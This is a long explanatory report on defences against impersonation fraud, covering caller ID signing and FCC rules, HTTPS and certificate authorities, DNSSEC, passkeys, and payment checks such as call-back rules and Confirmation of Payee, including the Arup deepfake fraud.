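The FCC has to report to Congress every three years on whether the system works. The first report, in December 2022, found the system effective as designed if carriers applied it properly, according to the FCC's later summary (2024). The trade associations INCOMPAS and CCA (2025) point out that the FCC assessed whether the technology authenticated caller ID, not whether illegal calls had decreased. Before the second report, the FCC asked the public what standard it should use, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025).

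The second report, released in December 2025, acknowledged the problem of improper attestations. The FCC cites it to support the point that such attestations can lead software to block or label the wrong calls.

There is little sign that the problem has gone away. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that Americans still receive billions of illegal robocalls a month. In 2024 people told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that they had lost $948 million to fraud that began with a phone call, with a median loss of $1,500. A 2026 report by the call-protection company Hiya found that 15% of respondents had lost money to a phone scam in the past year, with an average loss of $682. If those figures held for all of the roughly 260 million US adults, losses would total about $27 billion, or 28 times the amount reported to the FTC. Many victims never report their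 losses, and surveys can exaggerate them, so the true total is very uncertain.

In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC does not compare these losses with those from before 2021, and it asks the public what data could show a reduction in illegal calls. Signing may have prevented some fraud, but the available totals combine spoofed calls with other illegal calls. To measure the effect, researchers would need to count spoofed calls separately, before and after carriers began signing.

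### What the FCC proposed in May 2026

The FCC's proposal addresses both false attestations and lost signatures. Among other things, it would:

- let a carrier give an A only if it assigned the number itself or has acceptable proof, such as a certificate from the company that did, and not on the strength of a customer's general promise
- forbid carriers from deliberately choosing a non-IP route when an IP route is available
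- make every carrier in the middle sign unsigned calls that arrive from a non-IP network before passing them on over IP
- make carriers block domestic calls that reach them over IP without a signature, except emergency and other public safety calls
- set a base penalty of $1,000 for each call with an improper attestation

At that rate, Lingo's 3,978 calls would have carried a base penalty of almost $4 million. If a carrier earns a tenth of a cent per call, a million fraudulent calls would bring in $1,000, and the penalty for one of them would wipe out that revenue. But the penalty deters a carrier only if it expects the FCC to catch it and collect the money, and a company with few assets can close instead of paying.

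The blocking rule would provide real enforcement. Carriers cannot sensibly block every unsigned call today, because at 54.8% coverage, using the formula given earlier, a missing signature would only about double the odds that a call is fraudulent, even if fraudsters never obtained signatures. The FCC's rule would cover only unsigned domestic calls that arrive over IP. Once carriers have to sign calls from older networks, such a call should mean that somebody broke the rules. The FCC recognises that dishonest carriers might respond by connecting only through non-IP networks, and asks how it could prevent this.

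It also asks whether stricter standards would make an A trustworthy enough to justify forbidding carriers from blocking calls with an A or labelling them as spam. Such a ban would protect honest callers but also make a false A much more valuable to a scammer. It would be safer to wait until evidence such as data on invalid numbers shows that false attestations have become rare.

If the FCC adopts the rules, they will take effect no sooner than 12 months after it publishes them.

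### A genuine number and a cloned voice

A scammer can avoid spoofing by using a real number. TNS describes the use of SIM boxes, which place calls through many ordinary mobile SIM cards. Scammers can also get numbers from internet phone companies. In November 2026 the FCC tightened the conditions for these companies to get direct access to US numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted to deny such access to several Chinese telecom firms. A scammer with a legitimately assigned number can receive a correct A-level attestation, just as a thief with a lookalike domain can pass DMARC.

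The signature also covers only the call's details, not its audio. If the person behind the Biden robocalls had used a properly assigned number, an A attestation would have been correct even though the voice was fake. Listeners are unlikely to catch the fake, since in the experiment described earlier they usually judged a cloned voice and the real speaker to be the same person.

Signing could still help a grandmother whose phone shows her grandson's name when he calls. If carriers reliably blocked spoofed calls, a scammer who had cloned the grandson's voice could not easily make that name appear. The scammer would have to call from another number and explain why, perhaps by claiming to have lost his phone. The grandmother could then call her grandson's usual number before sending money.

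## HTTPS: how browsers and free certificates made encryption the default

HTTPS, the web's equivalent of caller ID signing, covers nearly every page people open, whereas caller ID signing covers about half of American calls. HTTPS is the secure version of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. It encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and lets the browser verify the website's domain. Thompson, Acer and colleagues report in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that Chrome used HTTPS for roughly 30% to 45% of page loads in 2015 and for 95% to 99% by about 2020. Most website owners switched without a legal deadline, while certificates were becoming free and browsers were putting sites without them at a disadvantage.

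### What a browser checks

Suppose Marta opens the roofing firm's website, roofer.example, on a café's Wi-Fi.

1. Her browser and the firm's server agree on a temporary secret key, which they use to encrypt the rest of the connection.
2. The server sends its certificate, which states that a certain public key belongs to roofer.example.
3. The browser checks that an authority on its list signed the certificate, usually through an intermediate key that the authority has also certified. It also checks that the name matches the address Marta opened and that the certificate has not expired.
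4. The server signs a record of the exchange so far with its secret key. A thief could copy the certificate, which is public, but could not make this signature.

Over plain HTTP, whoever runs the café's network could change the account number on the firm's payment page without Marta knowing. With HTTPS, they can't read the page, and her browser would detect any change.

For the most common type of certificate, called domain-validated, the authority checks only that the firm controls the domain, not whether it is honest.

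### From a minority of page loads to nearly all

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed picture of the transition, combining usage data from Chrome and Firefox with scans of websites. Among 100 popular sites not owned by Google, the share that sent visitors to HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. Among roughly a million sites, it rose only from 5% to 10% in ten months, although 40% supported HTTPS if the visitor asked for it.

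People spend most of their time on a few big sites, so the share of page loads using HTTPS rose much sooner than the share of websites using it. Mirian, Savage and Voelker (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, found that HTTPS protected most page visits because a popular minority of sites used it. Adoption also varied by country. In early 2017, Chrome users on Windows loaded 63% of pages over HTTPS in the United States and 36% in Japan.

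Even a simple count of page loads depends on how people browse. Suppose someone searches on Google, which uses HTTPS, and opens nine results that don't. If she opens each in a new tab, one of her ten page loads is secure. If she goes back to the results page between sites, Google's page loads nine times and half of her page loads are secure, even though she visited the same sites.

Growth in HTTPS use has largely stopped since 2020, mainly because of private sites such as office intranets and the settings pages of home routers. Millions of routers share the same local address, so no authority can certify that one of them owns it. In 2025, HTTPS accounted for 95% of page loads on Windows, or 98% if private sites are left out. Leaving them out raised the share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%.

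### Free certificates and growing penalties

HTTPS existed for more than a decade before most sites used it. In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), Ozment and Schechter noted that certificates cost between $20 and almost $1,000 and that fewer than 300,000 existed, when .com alone had 40 million domains. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but other sites did not adopt it. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (2016), Aertsen blames the delay on technical complexity and poor economic incentives.

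Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, reduced the price and effort of getting a certificate. A website's software requests a certificate, receives a random value and places it at an agreed location on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the value there, it issues the certificate for free. The software can repeat this every few weeks, so the owner doesn't have to remember to renew. By January 2017 Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates. Felt and colleagues credit the growth of HTTPS among less popular sites to Let's Encrypt and to website-building services such as Squarespace that added HTTPS for their customers.

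Google began favouring HTTPS sites in its search rankings in 2014, though HTTPS was only "a very lightweight signal". Browser makers restricted some new features to HTTPS sites, including service workers, which let a site keep working offline. Felt and colleagues think these features, along with public demand, persuaded many of the largest sites to adopt HTTPS.

Browsers then introduced warnings, starting with the pages where an eavesdropper could do the most harm. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to enter a password or card number on an HTTP page. In July 2018 Chrome started labelling every HTTP page "Not secure".

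Chrome has now gone further, on the schedule that Google announced in 2025. On 21 October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, reported that Chrome asks all users by default before it opens a public site without HTTPS. They give three reasons why the "Not secure" label was inadequate:

- People may not notice it.
- It appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have interfered.
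- It never appears at all if an HTTP address immediately redirects to an HTTPS one, though an attacker can hijack the redirect.

Users can still continue to the site or turn the setting off, and Chrome does not repeatedly warn them about insecure sites they visit regularly. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that Google thinks most people are unlikely to see the warning. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three.

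Google could not have introduced this warning in 2015, when it would have appeared on more than half of page loads. By 2025, even a warning on every insecure page would have interrupted only about one page load in 50. Milder measures came first and raised HTTPS use until the warning was tolerable. It is hard to say how much each measure contributed, because they overlapped and nobody ran a comparison without them. HTTPS use in Chrome was already rising in 2014, before Let's Encrypt opened.

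### Company names and padlocks that few people used

As browsers added warnings about insecure sites, they removed the signs that a site was secure. The most elaborate sign was the company name that browsers displayed for sites with an extended-validation (EV) certificate. To get this certificate, a company paid extra and waited days or weeks while an authority verified its legal identity. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* (2019) explains that the name was meant to assure people they had reached the legitimate site and not a copy.

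In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested whether people used the company name that Chrome displayed for sites with extended validation (EV) certificates. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of its users, while another 1% saw it as usual. Each group included millions of browsers. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have been more cautious, such as by leaving the site or not submitting forms. The researchers found no significant difference on most measures, including form submissions, downloads and use of saved card details. People who saw the name were more likely to click on it. The team also examined 20 popular EV sites separately, and one had slightly fewer visits from people who couldn't see the name.

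The team also surveyed more than 1,800 people about company names and over 1,000 about ways of displaying the web address. None of the 14 designs they tried significantly improved people's understanding of whether a login page was genuine.

The company names shown for EV certificates could be confusing or misleading. The budgeting site Mint appeared under the name of its legal owner, "Intuit Inc." In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as a well-known payments company, and got an EV certificate for it.

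Callan, who worked for the certificate seller Sectigo, objected in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* (2019) that EV certificates are highly effective at telling people whose site they are visiting. But an authority's careful checks achieve little if customers ignore the result, as the field experiment suggests they did. The experiment showed people genuine sites at their correct addresses, so it did not test whether a missing name would make someone look more closely at an obviously wrong address. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, acknowledged that no single study proved the names useless, but considered the evidence as a whole strong enough. In 2019 Chrome moved the name to a panel behind the padlock. Firefox made a similar change, and Safari had already removed the name in 2018.

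People did notice the padlock, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. 9to5Google quotes Google's 2021 finding that only 11% of study participants correctly understood what it meant. The FBI had warned in 2019 against trusting a site because of a padlock, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. In May 2023, Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon.

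By then, nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, according to a Google statement quoted in HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*. The automated check that saves an honest owner time also lets a thief get a certificate for a lookalike domain within minutes. Nearly all genuine sites have a padlock too, so the padlock no longer helps people tell genuine sites from fake ones. HTTPS still stops the café's network from changing the roofer's page, but Marta can't use it to tell that she is on the thief's site. Browsers try to warn her separately, using lists of known phishing sites.

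Thompson, Shelton and colleagues recommend prominent warnings when something is wrong, rather than small signs that all is well. In their conference slides, they compare this to a car, which has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

A browser's check depends on every authority on its list, because any of them can issue a certificate for almost any domain. In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but did not tell the browser makers, who found out in late August after an Iranian user reported that Chrome had rejected a certificate for Gmail. Chrome rejected it because the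 browser had a built-in list of the keys Google used, a protection that few other companies' sites had. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

As Amann, Gasser and colleagues note in *Mission Accomplished?* (2017), failures at certificate authorities led engineers to add new protections to HTTPS. One of the most important is Certificate Transparency, which makes it hard to issue a certificate in secret:

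1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to public logs run by several organisations.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the entry, and the authority attaches these promises to the certificate.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. Chrome and Safari have required them for new certificates since 2018.
4. Domain owners, or services that work for them, watch the logs for certificates they did not request.

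A log combines its entries into a tree of hashes with a single hash at the top. Deleting or changing an old entry would change the top hash, which outsiders can compare with earlier copies. They can also confirm that the log contains a certificate without downloading the whole log. For a log with a billion entries, they need only about 30 hashes.

Certificate Transparency makes a bad certificate visible but does not prevent one. If the roofing firm never checks the logs, a thief who tricks an authority into issuing a certificate for the firm's site may go unnoticed. Certificate Transparency also protects only people whose software requires the promises that a certificate will be logged.

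Web users depend on browser makers to block compromised certificates quickly, as a case in October 2026 showed. A researcher named Wayne reported that the secret keys of eight intermediate certificates from the certificate authority eMudhra were compromised. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that eMudhra had generated the keys with too little randomness, so anyone could forge a certificate for any website. According to Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, Wayne proved the compromise by signing the message "We have a problem here" with all eight keys. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Programs other than browsers often don't receive such blocks automatically. Jackson listed a fix for Node.js, which runs the server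 side of many websites, as still pending.

Browser makers can also impose new technical rules on every authority at once. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gave 102 days' notice that Chrome will stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a widely used type. The change is part of a faster move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. After 15 March 2027, people who visit a site that depends on such a key will see a full-page warning, so the site's owner will effectively have to get a new certificate. A browser maker loses little by rejecting a careless authority, whereas phone carriers earn money from the calls they accept. Google is not entirely neutral, however, because it runs a certificate authority of its own.

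### When adoption pays for itself

Ozment and Schechter offer an economic explanation of why useful security protocols fail to spread. The benefit of adopting one often depends on how many others have adopted it, while the cost stays the same. In their model, the benefit grows more slowly as adoption rises, but a straight line is enough to show the idea.

Suppose adopting costs each website owner 10. An owner gains 2 regardless of what others do, plus 20 times the share of owners who have already adopted, *x*. Adopting pays if

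2 + 20*x* > 10,

or once more than 40% have adopted. At 30%, an owner would gain 8 and pay 10, so the next owner stays out. If everybody adopted, each would gain 22 for a cost of 10, but nobody has a reason to go first.

| Situation | Net gain from adopting | Share needed before it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10 | 20*x* − 8 | 40% |
| Cost cut to 4 | 20*x* − 2 | 10% |
| Cost of 10, penalty of 8 for not adopting | 20*x* | None |

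With the penalty, the first adopter breaks even and every later one gains. A mandate for some owners can also work, but only if it covers enough of them to pass the threshold, and the card companies' rule for merchants evidently covered too few.

HTTPS partly fits this model. Let's Encrypt cut the cost, and browsers' "Not secure" labels penalised sites without it. But HTTPS protects a site's visitors immediately, even if no other site has it, so owners had less need to wait for each other than the example assumes. A bank also gains far more from HTTPS than a hobbyist does, which helps explain why adoption rose gradually rather than jumping once it reached a certain level.

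While few messages are signed, recipients also cannot safely reject unsigned ones, since many of them are genuine. Ozment and Schechter treat this as an extra obstacle for authentication protocols, and *Optional Security Is Not An Option* (Trammell, 2018) gives a similar reason why optional security is hard to deploy.

One solution is for adopters to declare that they use the protocol, as a domain does with a DMARC reject policy. Websites can do this with HSTS, which tells the browser to use only HTTPS for that site in future. HSTS cannot protect the first visit, so browsers also come with a built-in list of HTTPS-only sites. In February 2017, only 3% of the million sites that Felt and colleagues scanned used HSTS. Chrome's new default gives users some of the same protection even if a site's owner does nothing.

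### DNSSEC: a harder test of the model

Ozment and Schechter applied their model to DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the DNS, the directory that tells Marta's browser which server to contact for roofer.example. The directory's root operator signs the key for .com, the .com operator signs the keys of the domains below it, and each domain's owner signs its own entries. Ozment and Schechter expected those who would benefit from DNSSEC to adopt it widely because of government money for software, rules for public agencies, and other technologies that would work better with it. They were unsure how long this would take.

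Ozment and Schechter were too optimistic about DNSSEC adoption across most of the internet. By 2017 only about 1% of .com domains had DNSSEC signatures. The technologies that could build on DNSSEC gave domain owners little reason to adopt it, because they turned out to be useful without it. SPF and DKIM work with unsigned DNS records, as Ozment and Schechter recognised. They also hoped that DNSSEC would carry a record telling browsers to insist on HTTPS, but HSTS now does much of this without DNSSEC.

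HTTPS further reduced the benefit to owners of signing their domains. If an attacker forges a directory entry and sends Marta to the wrong server, that server normally has no valid certificate for roofer.example, so her browser stops her. Browsers also never warned visitors about unsigned domains, so owners saw no penalty for leaving theirs unsigned.

DNSSEC did spread in the Netherlands and Sweden, where the .nl and .se registries gave registrars, the companies that sell domain names, a discount for each domain they signed. By 2017 about half of .nl and .se domains were signed. In the model, a payment of 8 to each adopter removes the threshold just as a penalty of 8 does, but the registry pays. Ozment and Schechter had considered letting registries charge more for signed domains and warned that this would reduce adoption.

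The discounts also went to companies that could act on a large scale. A registrar that manages its customers' directory entries can automate signing and switch it on for all of them, so the roofing firm might have DNSSEC without knowing it. The Dutch and Swedish registries also promoted DNSSEC in other ways, so the effect of the discounts is hard to isolate, but a roughly fiftyfold difference from .com would be difficult to explain without them.

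## Passkeys: logins that cannot be given to an impostor site

HTTPS lets a browser verify a site's domain, but the user still has to notice if it is the wrong domain. A passkey removes that need by replacing the password with a secret key on the user's device. The device and browser will use the key only on the site it was made for, so a user fooled by a fake page still has no login to give it.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, introduced passkeys in 2022. They use a web standard called WebAuthn, whose third version W3C published in August as *Web Authentication* (2026). Passkeys bind a login to the site's address, as do security keys, which are small devices that usually plug into a computer. Much of the best evidence comes from security keys, which are older than passkeys.

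### One login, step by step

Suppose Marta's bank is at bank.example. To set up a passkey, she first logs in some other way. Her phone then makes a new pair of keys for that site. It keeps the secret key and sends the public key to the bank, which stores it with her account. The bank doesn't need a certificate for Marta's key because it received the key from her while she was logged in.

The next time she logs in:

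1. The bank's server sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it will accept only once.
2. The browser tells the phone which domain the page belongs to, and the phone looks for a passkey made for that domain.
3. Marta approves the login with her fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The phone uses the secret key to sign a record that covers the challenge and the site's address.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key it stored, and confirms that the challenge and the address are correct.

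Because the challenge changes every time, a thief who records one login cannot replay it later.

### A perfect copy of the bank's page

Suppose a thief uses AI to write Marta a flawless email about her mortgage application. The link leads to bank-login.example, where the thief has a valid certificate and an exact copy of the bank's page. Marta believes the page is real. The thief's software relays messages between the page and the real bank.

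| How Marta logs in | What she gives the fake page | What the thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The password | Log in until she changes it |
| Password and one-time code | Both | Log in, if the code reaches the bank before it expires |
| Passkey | Nothing | Nothing |

The thief can obtain a challenge from the bank and forward it to Marta. But her browser reports that the page is at bank-login.example, and her phone has no passkey for that domain. If the page asks for the bank.example passkey, the browser refuses, because only the bank's own addresses may use it. If Marta creates a new passkey for the fake site, her phone makes a new key pair, which does not work at the real bank.

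*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) gives the example of g00gle.com, which a hurried reader could mistake for google.com. Software compares the characters, so the resemblance doesn't matter. Marta also doesn't get the button to continue anyway that most browser warnings have. She can't read the secret key out to a caller either, because under the standard the device is expected to reveal it to nobody, "not even to the owner of the authenticator".

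Better AI makes Marta more likely to open the fake page, but it does not change the page's address, so her passkey still will not work there. The passkey therefore protects her much better than training, which at best cut clicks by a couple of percentage points in the large trials.

A passkey protects only the login. Marta could still type her card number into the fake page, or log in to her real bank and pay a forged invoice. *Authentication does not equal authorization* (White, 2026) points out that a passkey confirms who logged in but not what they intended.

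### Results against real attackers

Google tried security keys on its own staff first. According to PYMNTS's *Security Keys*, a two-year study of more than 50,000 employees concluded that the keys prevented account takeovers better than smartphones and other second checks. Google began requiring them in early 2017. In 2018, when it had more than 85,000 employees, it said it had seen no reported or confirmed takeovers of their work accounts since the requirement began. This claim comes from Google itself, has no comparison group, and leaves out undetected takeovers. The result is still notable because attackers have strong reasons to target Google.

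In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how well several defences stopped real attackers. Google asks for a second proof of identity when a login looks suspicious. The team searched login records from February to May 2018 for attempts by people who had stolen a password. They found that Google had asked phishers for further proof 50,867 times, and had asked people carrying out targeted attacks on 214 accounts 453 times. The table shows how often the attacker failed to provide the proof, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

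| Second proof | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user last logged in | 10% (±2) | – |
| The user's phone number | 26% (±1) | 50% (±20) |
| Code from an app | 94% (±7) | – |
| Code by text message | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 |

The margin for security keys is wide because the sample was tiny. It implies only about a dozen phishing attempts, which could all fail even if attackers could beat the keys a fifth of the time. A better reason to trust the 100% figure is that the keys' design explains it. The figures for text messages are more reliable, and they show that determined attackers got past a code about one time in four.

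These percentages measure attempts stopped, not accounts saved. Doerfler and colleagues counted an attempt as stopped even if the attacker skipped the request to try a different one, as phishers did with 38% of the requests for a text-message code. Google also chose which proof to ask for, so the groups of users differ. The attacks date from 2018, and software that relays codes automatically has become easier to get since then, so codes may well do worse today.

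Evidence on passkeys themselves is more limited. OneSpan's *FIDO Authenticate 2025*, an industry conference report by a company that sells login products, cites a drop of nearly half in PayPal's phishing-related losses after it introduced passkeys. Other changes at PayPal could have contributed, but a drop of half, rather than nearly all, is roughly what one would expect if many customers still used passwords.

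### Passkeys created, accounts enrolled and logins made

The largest adoption figures count passkeys rather than people, and one person may have dozens because each site needs its own. Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use* gives a total of over 3 billion for 2025, and the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated 5 billion in May 2026. The later estimate rests partly on the alliance's internal data, and the alliance's members include companies that promote passkeys.

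| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers with a passkey on at least one account (FIDO survey) | Apr 2026 | 75% |
| Consumers who regularly use passkeys when available (FIDO survey) | Apr 2026 | 49% |
| Accounts that could use a passkey (large services) | Oct 2025 | 93% |
| Accounts that had one (large services) | Oct 2025 | 36% |
| Logins that used one (large services) | Oct 2025 | 26% |
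| Logins to Google by Dashlane users | Jul 2025 – Jun 2026 | 28% |
| Logins to PayPal by Dashlane users | Jul 2025 – Jun 2026 | 18% |
| Logins to Amazon by Dashlane users | Jul 2025 – Jun 2026 | 17% |
| Logins to eBay by Dashlane users | Jul 2025 – Jun 2026 | 8% |

The survey covered 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly log in to online services. Someone with a passkey on one account and passwords on 50 others counts towards the 75%. The October 2025 figures come from the FIDO Alliance's Passkey Index, for which companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TikTok supplied their own data. These companies had been offering passkeys for one to three years, so they are probably well ahead of most sites.

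The last four rows come from the password manager Dashlane, as reported in Muncaster's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (2026). They cover only Dashlane's customers, who may care more about security than most people but also have less reason to switch, because Dashlane already remembers their passwords. GadgetBond's *Amazon expands passkey support across its apps and browsers* (2026) reports that more than 500 million Amazon customers use passwordless sign-in. That number doesn't show how often they use it, so the Amazon figure is a useful check.

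Bhardwaj and Sastry, who are independent of the industry, scanned the 100,000 most popular websites for passkey support. The more popular sites were much more likely to offer it. Many sites supported passkeys only by letting people log in through a company such as Google, which accepts them. But some major services still lack them. SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026) describes a list by the security researcher Scott Helme, in which one in four major services, including Netflix and Spotify, had no passkeys.

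Sites have a commercial reason to offer passkeys. Companies in the FIDO Alliance's index reported that passkeys cut sign-in time by 73%, and a site gains from faster logins whether or not other sites adopt passkeys. Passkeys therefore avoid the problem in Ozment and Schechter's model, where the first adopters lose more than they gain.

As with browsers and HTTPS, changing the default seems to matter a good deal. Google made passkeys the default for personal accounts in 2023, and Chambers, a columnist at 9to5Mac, links this to a rise of more than 350% in Google passkey use in Dashlane's 2025 data. After Microsoft did the same in May 2025, its passkey sign-ups rose by 120%, according to the consumer technology site Techlicious. Both increases started from a low base. Requiring passkeys is rarer than making them the default. Yahoo Japan has set its users a deadline of spring 2027, and Google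 Ads now requires a passkey for sensitive actions, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining passkey*. The Google Ads rule disrupted advertising agencies whose staff shared one login, because a passkey blocks a colleague on another computer just as it blocks a thief.

### Other ways into the account

Most sites add passkeys without removing passwords. If Marta's bank accepts either, a fake page can ask for her password, and her safety again depends on her noticing that this is odd. The best measure of protection would be the number of accounts on which the password no longer works, but none of the consumer figures above includes this. In the FIDO Alliance's survey of 1,400 decision-makers at large organisations, 68% had deployed or were deploying passkeys for staff, but 57% still relied on phishable methods for everyday logins. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec,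 2026) reports a survey by Yubico, which makes security keys, and the login company Okta, in which even among security professionals, 43% still used passwords to log in to work.

Sites keep these alternatives because people lose their phones and security keys. Doerfler and colleagues found that when Google asked users with two-factor login for their security key, they completed the request only 67% of the time. Almost everyone who tried the key succeeded, so many of the others probably didn't have it with them. Passkeys that sync between a person's devices make this problem less common, but a customer who loses their only phone still needs another way to log in.

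Account recovery is therefore a second login, and it is often weaker than the first. At the time of the 2019 study, Google sometimes let people without two-factor protection recover an account by answering easier questions, though it made them pass several and blocked attempts from risky devices. When a help desk handles recovery, an employee has to decide whether the caller is the customer. AI makes this harder because it can now give a caller a convincing voice and a well-researched story. A company can require a second registered device, a visit in person or a waiting period during which it alerts the account's owner. These checks work without anyone judging the voice, but they keep honest customers out for longer.

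An attacker can also wait until Marta has logged in. The bank's site then gives her browser a temporary token so that she doesn't have to use her passkey on every page. Malicious software on her computer may be able to copy that token, and whoever holds it can act as her until it expires. The bank can limit the damage by making sessions shorter and by asking for the passkey again before a large payment. Google has proposed tying the session to a key on the device.

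Passkeys also make people more dependent on a few companies. Apple, Google and Microsoft run the most widely used services for storing and syncing passkeys, so the account that syncs Marta's passkeys needs at least as much protection as her bank account. If she loses access to it and has no other device, she may lose all her passkeys at once. The standard also lets people copy passkeys by manual export, so someone might still trick a user into handing one over. The address check depends on the browser performing it correctly. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* describes how a company can now use one passkey across several of its sites, which is convenient but means that a passkey no longer always matches a single domain.

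### Why a photograph cannot work like a login

Signatures on media are similar to those used by passkeys, but they cannot stop a fake photograph from opening. A login has one verifier that both sides know in advance. Marta's bank stored her public key, chooses the challenge and controls the account. Because the bank knows that she has a passkey, it can refuse anyone who does not provide a valid signature.

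Viewers may come across a photograph years later, on a website that did not exist when the camera signed it. They cannot send the camera a fresh challenge, so the signature has to work for anyone at any time. It therefore remains valid when someone reposts the picture with a false caption. Binding the signature to one web address would prevent this, but it would also prevent a newspaper from reprinting the picture with a valid signature.

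Viewers also cannot refuse an unsigned picture the way a bank refuses a login without a valid signature. They have already seen the picture by the time they look for a signature, and most genuine pictures have none. Privacy is also harder to protect with signed pictures. Marta's phone uses a different key for each site, so her bank and her doctor cannot link her accounts by comparing keys. A photographer who wants strangers to recognise her signature has to use an identity they can all see, which may be dangerous if she works under a hostile government.

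A newsroom that receives pictures from its own photographers is much more like a bank. It can register each photographer's key and reject any file that isn't signed with one. But its readers would still have to trust the newsroom or find their own way to check the published picture.

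## Payment checks that do not depend on judging the message

Even when a passkey keeps a thief out of Marta's bank account, the thief can still trick her into logging in and sending the money herself. A company or bank can catch this fraud by checking something the thief's message can't change, such as the name on the receiving account. These checks matter most when the message is convincing, as it was in a fraud against the engineering firm Arup in January 2024.

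### How Arup lost HK$200 million

Police statements and press reports give this sequence:

1. In mid-January a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He initially suspected phishing, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024).
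2. He joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues. Business Insider India reports that everyone else on the call was an AI-generated fake, made from publicly available recordings. The call ended his doubts.
3. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$26 million), according to the South China Morning Post.
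4. He then raised the matter with headquarters and discovered the fraud, as Dezeen reports. The police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The employee's first suspicion was correct, but he dropped it because of the call. Telling him to look harder would have been poor advice, since people do little better than chance at detecting cloned voices and deepfake video.

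The Arup employee exposed the fraud by contacting headquarters. If he had called the financial officer on the number in Arup's own directory before the first transfer, he would probably have learned the truth a week earlier. A call-back rule can't have exceptions for secrecy or seniority, because someone posing as a senior officer can claim both.

Many companies require a second person to approve large payments. This helps only if the second person checks the request independently. Suppose a fake fools each of two people 20% of the time. If they check separately, it fools both 4% of the time. If the second joins the same video call or trusts the first, the figure stays close to 20%. In a case like Arup's, the second approver would need to stay off the call and confirm the transaction another way.

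A delay can also pass without anyone checking the payment. The employee took about a week to contact headquarters, so a one-day hold on each payment might have expired before anyone questioned it. A hold would be more useful if the payment system alerted the real financial officer during that time. Companies can also limit the total that staff send to new accounts, since a thief can split a large sum to stay under a limit on single payments.

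The bank could have checked whether the name on each account matched the intended recipient, but this would probably have been the weakest safeguard here. The fraudsters could have given the employee the real names on the accounts, and he might not have found them odd because he believed he was paying for a secret deal.

### Checking the name on the account

British banks used to route transfers by sort code and account number alone. A customer could type a roofing firm's name next to a thief's account number, and the payment would go through. Confirmation of Payee also checks the name. The largest banking groups began introducing it in 2020, and it expanded in October 2023 and October 2024, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

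Suppose Marta has a British bank account and owes the roofing firm £4,100. She enters the firm's name and account number. Her bank sends them to the receiving bank, which compares the name with its records and replies before she confirms the payment.

| | Genuine invoice | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Name Marta enters | Roofer Ltd | Roofer Ltd |
| Account number on the invoice | 3317 | 5508 |
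| Account holder in the receiving bank's records | Roofer Ltd | J. Brown |
| Result | Match | No match |
| What Marta sees | The name matches | A warning that it does not |

A forged invoice can't change the receiving bank's records, however good it is. If the name Marta enters differs only slightly from the name on the account, her bank shows her the account name. But she can still ignore a warning and pay.

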